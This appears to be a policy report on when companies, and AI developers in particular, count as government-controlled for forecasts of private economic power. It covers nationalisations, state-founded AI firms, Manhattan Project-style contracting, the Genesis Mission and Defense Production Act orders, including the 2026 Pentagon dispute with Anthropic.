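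President Obama called the government "reluctant shareholders", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama vows to take passive role*. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Fact Sheet* (2009), the government would not interfere in daily operations, no government employee would sit on the board, and the Treasury would vote only on core matters such as the choice of directors and major transactions.

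This left the government with a lot of power. The Treasury could appoint most of the first directors and vote on their successors. Under the plan, a health care trust for retired workers held 17.5% of the shares but could not vote them, so the Treasury had nearly three-quarters of the usable votes. The government had also settled the company's strategy before becoming its owner. It rejected the first restructuring plan and accepted a second, under which the company would close 11 facilities, idle three more and build a small car in an idle American factory.

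The government could choose General Motors' leaders and was entitled to most of any dividends on ordinary shares. It left products and prices to the managers once the restructuring was settled. It had no separate right to give the board orders, but had little need for one. Its promise to stay out was a policy it could have changed at any time. On the four questions, General Motors was therefore under effective government control while the Treasury had a majority.

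That lasted until November 2010, when a public share sale cut the Treasury's stake to about a third. For the next three years, the company is better described as private with a large state shareholder, although federal limits on executive pay remained. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, at a loss of $10.5 billion, according to Michigan Public's *GM is government motors no more* (2013).

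### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks, bundle them into securities and guarantee investors against most losses from borrowers who don't pay. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, put both into conservatorship in September 2008. In return for promising to keep them solvent, the Treasury received preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of each company's ordinary shares for almost nothing. It has never used that right, so private investors still hold the ordinary shares.

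As conservator, the agency has the powers of the companies' directors, officers and shareholders. In March 2025 its director, Bill Pulte, replaced many members of the two boards and made himself chairman of both. The agency can decide which loans the companies buy and what they charge for guarantees. Most of the companies' earnings since 2008 have gone to the Treasury, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of Recapitalizing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Through Administrative Actions*. The government has the stronger position on all four questions.

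Even so, two parts of the federal government classify the companies differently. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, counts them as effectively part of the government. The Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, treats them as nongovernmental and records only the cash that passes between them and the Treasury. Counting the two companies' operations added $291 billion to the CBO's August 2009 estimate of that year's deficit.

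The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and OMB disagree about how the budget should show the government's relationship with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, not about who controls the companies. CBO's *Accounting for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the Federal Budget* describes them as "currently controlled by the government" even where it explains OMB's treatment. According to the Senate Budget Committee, OMB focuses on money that enters and leaves the government, and CBO on the risks the government takes by backing the companies. A forecast question that relied on "official US classification" could therefore have two correct answers, while a question about who can direct the company would have only one.

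The conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also show that a takeover meant to be temporary can last many years. *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (Mueller, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to deal with the companies' ownership "the next year, the year after". By then the conservatorships had lasted 18 years, far longer than the five years after AGI that Metaculus asks about.

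### Saudi Aramco, 1973–1988

The Saudi state bought Aramco, the company that produced nearly all of the country's oil, from its American owners in stages. IGF's *Saudi Arabia*, a case study from an intergovernmental forum on mining, puts the state's share at 25% in 1973, 60% in 1974 and 100% in 1980. The last purchase took financial effect from 1976, as Saudi Aramco's *1980s* confirms. The American companies agreed to each step and kept their managers in place, and those managers gradually trained Saudis to replace them. The cabinet did not set up a state company to take formal control of the industry until 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Will Form State Oil Firm to Reduce U.S. Role*.

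The Saudi state's influence over Aramco did not track its ownership share. In October 1973, when it owned only a quarter of the company, the government ordered Aramco to cut production and stop shipments to the United States. Aramco obeyed, although its other owners were American. By 1980 the state owned all of Aramco but left much of the management to the people already running it.

IGF credits this autonomy for much of Aramco's later success. Engineers rather than politicians held most senior posts, and the company stayed fairly insulated from politics in Riyadh. Petromin, a state company founded in 1962 to do similar work, hired people for political reasons, ran late on its projects and never made a profit. But Aramco answered to the king, who guaranteed its independence and could give it jobs that had nothing to do with oil. King Abdullah, for example, had it manage the construction of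 a $20 billion university.

To answer the four questions for Aramco, the state could choose the company's leaders from 1974 at the latest, because it held most of the shares. It also decided how much oil the company produced, could overrule the board, and received most of the profit. Managers made many decisions well without interference, but only because the king let them. Under the exclusion, Aramco therefore stopped counting as private in 1974. One could also argue for October 1973, but the state's order that month came during a war, and the statisticians' rule does not count wartime powers.

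### When ownership and direction come apart

A state can own a company without directing it, and direct a company without owning it. Forecasters therefore need to look at both.

| State's stake | Who makes the main decisions | Example | Under the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with votes | The state | British Steel since July 2026 | Not private |
| Majority, with votes | Managers, because the state lets them | General Motors until November 2010 | Not private |
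| Majority, without votes or other powers | Managers, whether the state likes it or not | A public fund whose voting rights a law has suspended | Private |
| Minority or none | The state | The railways, 1917–1920 | Not private |
| Minority or none | Private owners and their managers | General Motors, 2010–2013 | Private |

The second row is the most open to objection. In 2009 General Motors designed, priced and sold its cars much like any other carmaker, so someone interested in how much the state interferes could reasonably call it private. But the forecasts concern power that private people hold. Directors who keep their jobs only as long as the Treasury approves don't have that power, even if the Treasury approves of everything they do. Voting control is also much easier to check than state interference, because anyone can look up who holds 60.8% of a company, while a phone call from an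 official to a chief executive may never become public.

The third row covers a state that owns most of a company but can't use its votes. Kalash proposed that states hold any shares in AI companies through a separate fund with capped or suspended votes. He had small stakes in mind, but his reasoning would also apply to a 60% stake, as long as ministers couldn't restore the votes at will. If they could, the company would belong in the second row. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to take 50% of the big AI companies raises the same issue.

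The date on which a forecast resolves also matters, because nationalised companies can become private again, as the railways and General Motors did. A company that a government takes over in 2029 and sells in 2033 would count as private in a forecast that resolves in 2036. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would still not count as private if the Treasury sold its stake but the conservatorships continued, or if the conservatorships ended after the Treasury had converted its rights into a majority of the votes.

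### Companies that a state founded

Some AI companies never need to be nationalised because a government controlled them from the start. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN is the clearest example. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025 as a company of the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and became its chairman. He is also the country's prime minister and chairs the fund. HUMAIN builds data centres and AI models and sells them to businesses, but it is still state-controlled, so the exclusion applies to it from the beginning, however large it grows.

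Abu Dhabi set up MGX, an investment company for AI and related technology, in March 2024. Its founding partners were Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, and the AI company G42. Its first chairman was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of the country's president. The exclusion should remove MGX too, since its leadership and founding money can both be traced to the state.

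HUMAIN put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, which made it a significant minority shareholder, according to Nairametrics. Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026) reports that MGX took part in OpenAI's funding round in November. Both stakes are far below a majority, so xAI and OpenAI remain private for the forecast unless either stake came with unusual rights, such as a veto over strategy.

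G42 is harder to classify. Sheikh Tahnoon became its chairman too, but its shareholders include private investors as well as Mubadala. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and got a seat on the board. G42 does not publish a full list of its owners, so outsiders can't work out who controls it by counting votes. If the sheikh controls the company as a member of the government, the exclusion for government-controlled companies applies. If he controls it as a private investor who also holds office, a strict reading would leave G42 in the forecast, as it would a company owned by a rich American cabinet secretary.

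This distinction matters much less in Abu Dhabi than in Washington, because the ruling family appoints the government and controls the largest state funds. An American official's company could sue the government and expect a fair hearing, while G42 is unlikely to defy a policy that its chairman helps to make. The exclusion should therefore probably apply to G42 as well, but the evidence is weaker than for HUMAIN or MGX. Question writers could avoid the dispute by stating whether a company counts as government-controlled when a senior official runs it in a private capacity.

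## Government-led programmes on the model of the Manhattan Project

A government can also direct the development of a technology without taking over a company, by setting up its own project and hiring private companies to do the work. People who expect the United States to do this with advanced AI usually have in mind the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The project belonged to the state, but its contractors stayed private.

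### Who ran the Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt put the US Army in charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942, and General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers directed it from that September. The government owned the main plants, and companies and universities ran them under contract. DuPont operated the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, which made plutonium. Union Carbide worked at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs. The government owned the plutonium and enriched uranium, and it alone decided how to use them.

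*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the project's cost at about $2 billion, a little under 1% of US spending on the Second World War. More than 80% of it went on the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but turnover was high (a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month), so the contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended.

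The Manhattan Project cost about 0.3% of American output from 1943 to 1945. The same share of three years' output today would be about $280 billion. That is less than a third of the nearly $900 billion that Anthropic alone has promised to spend on computing, though it may spend that over more than three years. A government spending on that scale would therefore not clearly outspend even one leading AI company, and would probably need the companies' chips and staff.

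DuPont hesitated to take on the Manhattan Project's plutonium plants because reactors were far outside its experience and its engineers thought regular production by 1945 was unlikely. It accepted in December 1942 and later signed a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. Under such a contract, the government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee agreed in advance, so the contractor can't earn more by spending more.

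DuPont took a fee of only one dollar because critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and it wanted to avoid another accusation of profiteering. The government received all the patent rights and promised to cover any losses. Time's *How to Make a Buck* put the cost of the Hanford plant at $350 million and noted that the government took years to pay the fee.

DuPont insisted on complete control of the work and got it, but this covered only how to design, build and run the plants. The government had already decided that the plants would make plutonium and who would receive it. Outside the project, DuPont remained an ordinary company with a large chemical business. The government did not control the company itself, and DuPont was free to leave the project. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement, and its president declined when the secretary of war,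 Robert Patterson, pleaded with the company to stay.

General Electric later ran Hanford, but the government still owned the plant. The exclusion would therefore cover the plutonium project but not DuPont itself, which would count as private throughout the war. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the army in 1947, kept the same system. *Economy in Government Contracting* described the atomic energy enterprise as "largely owned by the people of the United States", even though DuPont, Union Carbide and the University of California ran major parts of it. Contractors still run almost all of the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

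### Splitting a company's output

An AI company could make a similar deal, training one line of models for a state project while selling another to the public. The exclusion, in its general form, determines only whether a company counts as private, not whether its work for the state should count towards its size. Counting all the state work would credit private owners with something they can't direct, but excluding the whole company would leave out the commercial business they still run.

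A better rule is to split the output by who makes the decisions. A product line counts as the state's if the government decides both whether to make it and who may use it. Everything else counts as the company's, including ordinary sales to government customers. Shared costs, such as computing, should be divided by how much each side actually uses. The company's fee for running the project counts as private, because its directors can spend it as they like.

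Suppose GWP is $200 trillion and a company counts as dominant if its value added is more than half of that. One company sells $110 trillion of AI services to the public. It also runs a state project, for which the government pays $29 trillion in costs and a $1 trillion fee. The company buys $30 trillion of computing from others, a third of it for the project, and buys nothing else.

| Trillions of dollars | Commercial business | State project | Whole company |
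|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| Computing bought from others | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Value added | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Share of GWP | 45% | 10% | 55% |

The company as a whole is above the threshold, but its commercial business alone is below it. Counting the $1 trillion fee as private raises the private share to only 45.5%, so the company is still not dominant under this rule.

The result depends heavily on how the computing is divided between the project and the commercial business. If all $30 trillion of it were assigned to the project, the commercial business would have a value added of $110 trillion and would pass the threshold. A company with a cost-plus contract also has a reason to charge shared costs to the project, because the government pays them. Records of which side used the chips would be a safer basis for the division than the company's invoices.

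DuPont made this kind of split easy by keeping all its work on the project in a separate division. An AI company would find it harder, because developers often train one general model and adapt it for many uses. If the company trains that model on its own initiative and gives the government a copy, its commercial sales stay private. But if the government decides when the training starts and stops, it also decides what the company can sell next year, so the exclusion should probably cover the whole company.

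One way to check a company's independence is to ask what it could still sell if the government project ended. DuPont would still have had nylon, but an AI company whose only competitive model belonged to the state would have almost nothing, so its independence would be mostly formal.

### The IAPS workshop

In a three-hour online workshop, IAPS asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy how likely a project like this is. It published the results in 2025. The experts had worked at places such as the Department of Defense, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public sector divisions of two large AI companies.

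The workshop was about the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster, so that a leading team can do ten weeks' work in one. Participants estimated the chance that this system comes from a project led by the US government, assuming that someone in the United States develops it by the end of 2035. A project counts as government-led only if the government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, acquires the finished model, and can use it as it sees fit.

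The average estimate was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and experts 40%. Participants' 90% intervals averaged 11% to 61%. Each interval was the participant's guess at where a perfectly rational and informed forecaster's estimate would fall, so the participants thought better information could easily move their answers a long way. Discussion barely brought the participants' estimates closer together.

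The participants had some reason to give higher estimates, because IAPS showed them data on 35 past American innovations, grouped into five overlapping classes. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of the past advances in AI. A statistical tool that gave all five classes equal weight put the chance at 59%. Eight participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but the average stayed far below 59%.

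Four participants thought the government would prefer to support private companies, and four thought the system might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise a project. Three cited national security as a reason for a government-led project, especially if China seemed close to catching up. If the government did lead the project, the participants saw a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it.

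The 34% is the total for five possible forms. IAPS did not ask whether the companies involved would still be private, so the last column of the table applies the exclusion to IAPS's definitions.

| Form of project | Chance | Would the exclusion cover the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium of several laboratories | 14% | Usually not, unless the members merge into one body under government control |
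| Single private contractor | 9% | No, if it keeps a business of its own |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Yes, though not a contractor that only runs it |
| Nationalised company | 4% | Yes, if the state takes the whole company |
| Private company under legal compulsion | 3% | Usually not, unless the orders cover most of its main decisions |

The government laboratory and the nationalised company are the clearest cases for the exclusion, but they make up only 8 of the 34 percentage points. Some of these cases would still leave a private company in place. Under the IAPS definition, a nationalised project starts in a private laboratory and finishes in a government one. The state might take only the team or the unfinished model, in which case the company would lose that project but keep everything else.

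The consortium is the largest source of uncertainty. Companies that lend staff and chips to a joint project can take them back and keep competing, much as DuPont went back to chemicals. But the definition also covers a government combining several laboratories into one organisation. If OpenAI and Anthropic were merged this way, the exclusion would remove both from the forecast. IAPS did not estimate how much of the 14% comes from mergers.

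A government-led project, as IAPS defines it, can also leave the company with a great deal of power. A contractor may keep its own copy of the finished model and sell it around the world. IAPS notes that a project might qualify if the president could halt a training run and a law required the company to hand over a copy of the model. The company's board could still choose its executives, its other products and its prices. Such a company could come to dominate the world economy and still count as private, even though its most important model came from a government-led project.

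This may partly explain why Metaculus forecasters gave only an 11% chance that the first AGI would come from a government project. A company working under contract to the government is still a corporation, so some of the cases counted in the 34% might not count towards the 11%. The two forecasts also use different tests for the AI system. Neither number is the chance that the exclusion will remove the leading company. That chance could be lower than 34%, because most of the five forms usually leave companies private. It could also be higher, because it includes takeovers that happen after the system exists, which the workshop left out.

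### Counting past innovations

Another estimate comes from an exploratory study of important innovations between 1886 and 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. It counted the US government as in control if the government could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. By this test, the government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 innovations, or 28%. The 7.7 is a fraction because several parties sometimes shared control.

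The rate of government control was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War, and 19% in other years. It was 38% for technologies that would cost more than $1 billion at today's scale, and 24% for the rest. AI development is expensive, so the author suggested giving the expensive cases three times as much weight, which raises the overall rate to 31%. But these differences rest on very few cases. Only eight of the technologies were expensive, and the government controlled three of them.

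A reader disputed some of the study's classifications. The study classified the aeroplane as having been developed without government control, although companies such as Boeing and Lockheed built aircraft for the government during the Second World War. It classified the decoding of the human genome the same way, although the reader said the government had started, largely funded and directed that work. The author replied that the classifications were imperfect but reasonable, and that most came from the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways, who treated the Wright brothers as the inventors of the aeroplane. The reader answered that, by this logic, AI could not be under government control either, because neural networks were invented decades ago with little government involvement.

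The critic has a point, because the result depends on which stage of a technology counts as the invention. Counting the human genome as fully under government control would raise the rate from 28% to 32%, and counting the aeroplane as well would raise it to 35%. The later stage matters more for forecasts about dominant companies, because economic power in aviation came much more from selling aircraft worldwide than from the Wright brothers' first flight.

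The agreement between the 28% and the workshop's 34% is weaker evidence than it looks. Anderson-Samways also co-wrote the IAPS report, so the historical data overlap. The 28% also includes innovations from outside the United States, while the workshop assumed that an American developer would come first, which should make American government control more likely.

The study is also limited for this purpose because it classified technologies rather than companies. It treated people on the Manhattan Project as working mainly for the government, whatever their other affiliations. That makes sense for deciding who controlled the atomic bomb, but it does not mean that the government controlled DuPont.

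### Proposals for an AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that there would be "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. "The Project", as he called it, did not have to involve formal nationalisation. It could be a joint venture between AI developers, cloud companies and the government, or resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin. Lockheed Martin is a private company with a very large government customer, so an AI company in its position would normally count as private too. But if developers put all their researchers and chips into a joint venture and the government had the final say, forecasts of private economic power would exclude nearly everything the companies did, even though they might still exist legally.

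The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024. It wanted the government to give leading AI, cloud and data centre companies multiyear contracts and funding. This is similar to DuPont's role as a private contractor in the original Manhattan Project, and would not by itself take any company out of private hands.

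According to IAPS, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast in 2025 that the government would have a close partnership with the leading American developer by 2027, including control over key decisions about training and deployment. The exclusion would probably cover that developer even if the government owned none of its shares.

In late 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* was May 2028, with a range around it of October 2025 to December 2038. That forecast is now two years old and came from only 71 people.

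### The Genesis Mission

The United States has so far started something much more modest. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as an effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The Department of Energy leads it, with help from its 17 national laboratories and more than a dozen federal agencies. Darío Gil, the official in charge, has complained that people pay too much attention to the AI and forget that it is "for science, for engineering", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*.

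The government chooses the scientific challenges and the research teams. By October 2026 it had selected 297 projects, including 12 larger ones that share $159 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One of the larger projects simulates a fusion device and another designs enzymes. Researchers use advanced AI models through a shared platform, which the department demonstrated in July. They pick a model and generate a key to access it, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*.

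Unlike the Manhattan Project, the mission receives large contributions from companies. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The total is about eight times the $293 million the department had offered research teams. OpenAI's commitment, though, is only 0.4% of its annualized revenue in November.

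OpenAI and Anthropic remain privately controlled under these arrangements, and they still decide what to train, whom to sell it to and at what price. The government gets access to AI models but not the power to start and stop their development. The mission would therefore fail the IAPS test for a government-led project to build advanced AI, although the government clearly leads the scientific programme.

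The part of the Genesis Mission that most resembles the Manhattan Project is probably the work of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. According to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026), the agency will focus on classified AI development and advanced models. If it hired a company to build a secret model that only the government could use, the model would count as the state's. The company would still count as private, as long as it could turn down the next contract and had other models to sell.

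## Forced production

DuPont could turn down the government's next contract. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order a company to accept government contracts and fill them before other work. The company's owners keep their shares and its directors keep their seats. Whether the government then has effective control depends on how much of the company's work the orders take up, how long they last, and what else officials can get by threatening to issue them.

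### What the Act allows

The best-known power is the priority order, officially a "rated order". The president can require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when necessary for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Under federal regulations, a company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, or 10 if the order has the higher of the two ratings. If it usually sells the item, it generally has to accept, and it has to make other customers wait if it can't otherwise deliver on time. It then places rated orders with its own suppliers, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

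A company has few grounds for refusing an order. It can refuse if it does not supply the item or if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Wilfully refusing a valid order is a crime that carries up to a year in prison.

A company under a priority order can still charge the government its ordinary price, but no more than it charges others for comparable orders. It can sell its remaining capacity to anyone, and customers can't claim damages for delays the order causes. The order does not change who owns the company, who sits on its board or what it does with its profit.

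The allocation power goes further by letting the president direct how a whole market uses scarce materials, services or facilities. An allocation order could require AI developers to reserve a fifth of their chips for future rated orders. To control a civilian market this way, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without badly disrupting civilian supply. Presidents have rarely used this power since the Cold War.

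The Act also lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments to companies that expand production. In October 2026 President Trump said he would use the Act to spend $150 million on raising fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticised presidents of both parties for subsidising favoured industries by defining national defence ever more broadly. But a company can decline a loan, so this part of the Act gives the government much less power over the company than a priority order does.

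The government can also demand information about an industry. In 2023 President Biden used this power to make AI developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Another power lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements in which competitors work together with some protection from antitrust law. Neither power gives the government control of a company.

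The original Act was much stronger. It let the president requisition equipment, supplies and materials for compensation, but Congress allowed this power to lapse in 1953. It also gave up the powers to settle labour disputes and to control consumer and property loans, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. Today the president can use the Act to make a chipmaker sell to the army first, but not to take over its factory.

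### Is the Act in force?

Most of the Act's powers were in force at the start of December 2026, but only until 11 December. Congress had extended them from 30 September to that date in a clause of a spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The president signed the bill on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, but it sometimes misses the deadline, and the powers lapsed from October to November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, though they can arguably still place rated orders under contracts already signed, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Four provisions never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the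 Defense Production Act* (2025), including the protection for companies that delay other customers' orders and the rule that the president needs Congress's approval to control prices under the Act.

In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. The bill would also limit priority orders to formally declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit might not restrain a president much, because presidents often declare national emergencies and keep them in force for years. For a forecast that resolves in 2036, it is safest to assume that some version of the Act will still exist.

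### The steel mills, 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Truman thought a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons, so on 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills, but as managers for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

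The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that the president could seize the mills only if a law or the Constitution gave him the power, and that neither did. In 1947, Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes. The Defense Production Act still contained its requisition power in 1952, but the government had not followed the required procedure, which it called "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

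Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and later courts have relied heavily on his separate opinion. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's wishes. A president who seized an AI company without a law allowing it would probably be in the weakest position, since Congress once granted a power to requisition property and then let it lapse.

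The ruling would still protect an AI company less than it protected the steelmakers. The government held the mills for eight weeks before the decision, then returned them in working order. If officials held an AI developer for eight weeks, they could copy its models. A court could order them to delete the copies but could hardly check that they had.

Congress has also left at least one seizure law in place. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can order goods for the exclusive use of the armed forces, and can take over and run a company's plant if the company refuses to fill the order or to sell at a price the government considers reasonable. The law covers "articles or materials", and it is unclear whether an AI model that customers reach over the internet counts as either. But a president who used this law would have a much better legal case than Truman had.

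### From soldiers in the office to ventilators

Truman's predecessor, Franklin Roosevelt, had seized many plants and mines during the Second World War, often to end labour disputes. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, he sent about 2,500 soldiers to a strikebound aircraft factory in Inglewood, California. The company's managers soon resumed production, and the government left within a month. In 1943 Congress passed a law that expressly allowed such seizures.

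The retailer Montgomery Ward resisted more strongly. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to extend a union contract as the government demanded, and in April 1944 soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office. The government soon returned the business, but the army seized its facilities in seven cities that December and kept them until October 1945. Shareholders owned the company throughout. By the four questions, the government controlled the seized facilities, where it could override the board, but not the rest of the company.

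The ventilator order to General Motors in 2020 was much milder. On 27 March, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump told his health secretary to use the Defense Production Act to make the company accept and prioritise contracts for ventilators. General Motors was already preparing to build them with a smaller firm, Ventec. In April it received a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, and it finished them around the start of September.

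That contract was worth about 0.4% of General Motors' revenue for the year. The company kept its board and went on designing and pricing its own cars. The Act may have sped up the work, but the government did not control General Motors.

### The threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against the AI developer Anthropic (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press, 26 February 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the company to let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose, and gave it until 27 February to agree. Anthropic's contract did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

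Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He also pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by threatening both to label the company a security risk and to treat its model as essential to national security. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of issuing an order under the Act, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

The Act was a doubtful basis for the demand. Its main purpose is to put the government ahead of other customers for something a company already sells, but the Pentagon already had Claude and objected to the terms. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were part of its regular terms of sale, which would be grounds for rejecting an order. It could also have argued that a model retrained to do what it had refused was a different product that the company did not supply. Forcing engineers to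 change how a model responds might also violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

The government would have had arguments too, because the Act's wording is broad and courts usually defer to presidents on national security. No court decided the matter, so the next company to receive such a threat won't know much more about its rights.

Suppose the Pentagon had issued the order and won in court. The contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.25% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026. If the order only removed the limits on military use, Anthropic would have lost one decision about one customer and kept nearly all its other decisions, so the exclusion would not apply. An order to retrain the model would be more serious, because officials would be deciding part of what the company trains. If Anthropic then had to sell the retrained model to everyone, officials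 would be shaping its main product.

### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

In a hypothetical scenario, Jensen Huang resigns as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on 12 November 2026 after a personal scandal that raises security concerns. Days later, the board says it does not plan to bring him back, but on 23 November it announces that it has voted unanimously to reinstate him.

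The Washington Post then reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage over the board. The Post cited three unnamed people, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. One of them, an administration official, said the government could use the law to "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects". That would have left the company fewer chips to sell to its other customers, as Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* explained.

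A Pentagon official, also unnamed, said the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor Feinberg had made such a proposal. Even in the Post's account, it was unclear whether the idea had reached the president or Nvidia, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not seen the discussions as a threat.

Trump's own part is much better established, because he described it himself. Tom's Hardware reported that he confirmed calling into a board meeting to press for Huang's return. Sharma reported in *‘Never happened’* that Trump told one interviewer "I convinced them". Nvidia acknowledged only that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that the reinstatement posed no security risk.

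Two experts who spoke to the Post doubted that officials could have used the Act this way. Peter Harrell of Georgetown University did not see how they could use it to restore an executive. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said its text did not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts, and that export controls would have put more pressure on the company. A threat can still work without a sound legal basis. A board might well give in to avoid months of lost sales, even if it expected to win in court eventually.

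Choosing the chief executive is one of the statisticians' indicators of control, so this case is closer to government control than the ventilator order was. Still, the board made the decision and could have refused, and intervening successfully once is not the same as having a lasting right to appoint the chief executive. Nvidia should therefore still count as private.

That would change if running the company normally required the president's approval. If he had two more chief executives removed and the board cleared every candidate with the White House, he would in practice have the power to appoint the chief executive, even if the company's articles didn't give it to him.

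### The Dutch order over Nexperia

The Netherlands went further with Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, because he feared the company's technology and production would leave Europe. For up to a year, Nexperia needed his permission to move assets or make major changes to its business or staff. The state did not buy a share, and ordinary production could continue.

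A court in Amsterdam separately suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. Nexperia's own managers had asked the court to act. The court used general company law, so the change of leadership is not evidence that the minister controlled the company.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers around the world began to run short of simple chips. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after about seven weeks.

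The minister's veto stopped the owner from changing Nexperia but did not let him choose its products or customers. For those seven weeks, Nexperia is best described as a private company under unusually tight restrictions. The same order would constrain an AI developer more, because it must constantly buy chips, hire researchers and start training runs to keep up with its rivals. If every such step needed a minister's permission for several years, the minister would in effect be setting the company's strategy.

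### When an order becomes control

No official rule says how large an order has to be before a company stops being private, so any threshold is a judgment. A reasonable one has two parts, and meeting either would be enough:

- The government can appoint or dismiss the company's leaders, or give its board orders on most important matters.
- Compulsory orders take up more than half of the company's capacity and are due to last at least a year.

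Government power over a company's leaders counts from the first day, as it did at British Steel. Orders for capacity count only if they are large and long, because a company can usually absorb a small or brief one. The threshold for size is half the company's capacity, because beyond that the government decides how more of it is used than the directors do. The threshold for length is a year, because that is long enough to replace the company's annual plan rather than delay it, and because forecasts of economic dominance usually compare yearly output.

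Some members of Congress have also proposed a one-year limit on the president's use of the Act to control a civilian market. Their amendment, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026), would allow one extension of up to 180 days.

Suppose an AI company has a million chips. It uses 400,000 to develop new models and 600,000 to serve customers, who pay it $60 billion a year, or $100,000 per chip serving them. One chip working for one month is a chip-month, so the company has 12 million chip-months a year.

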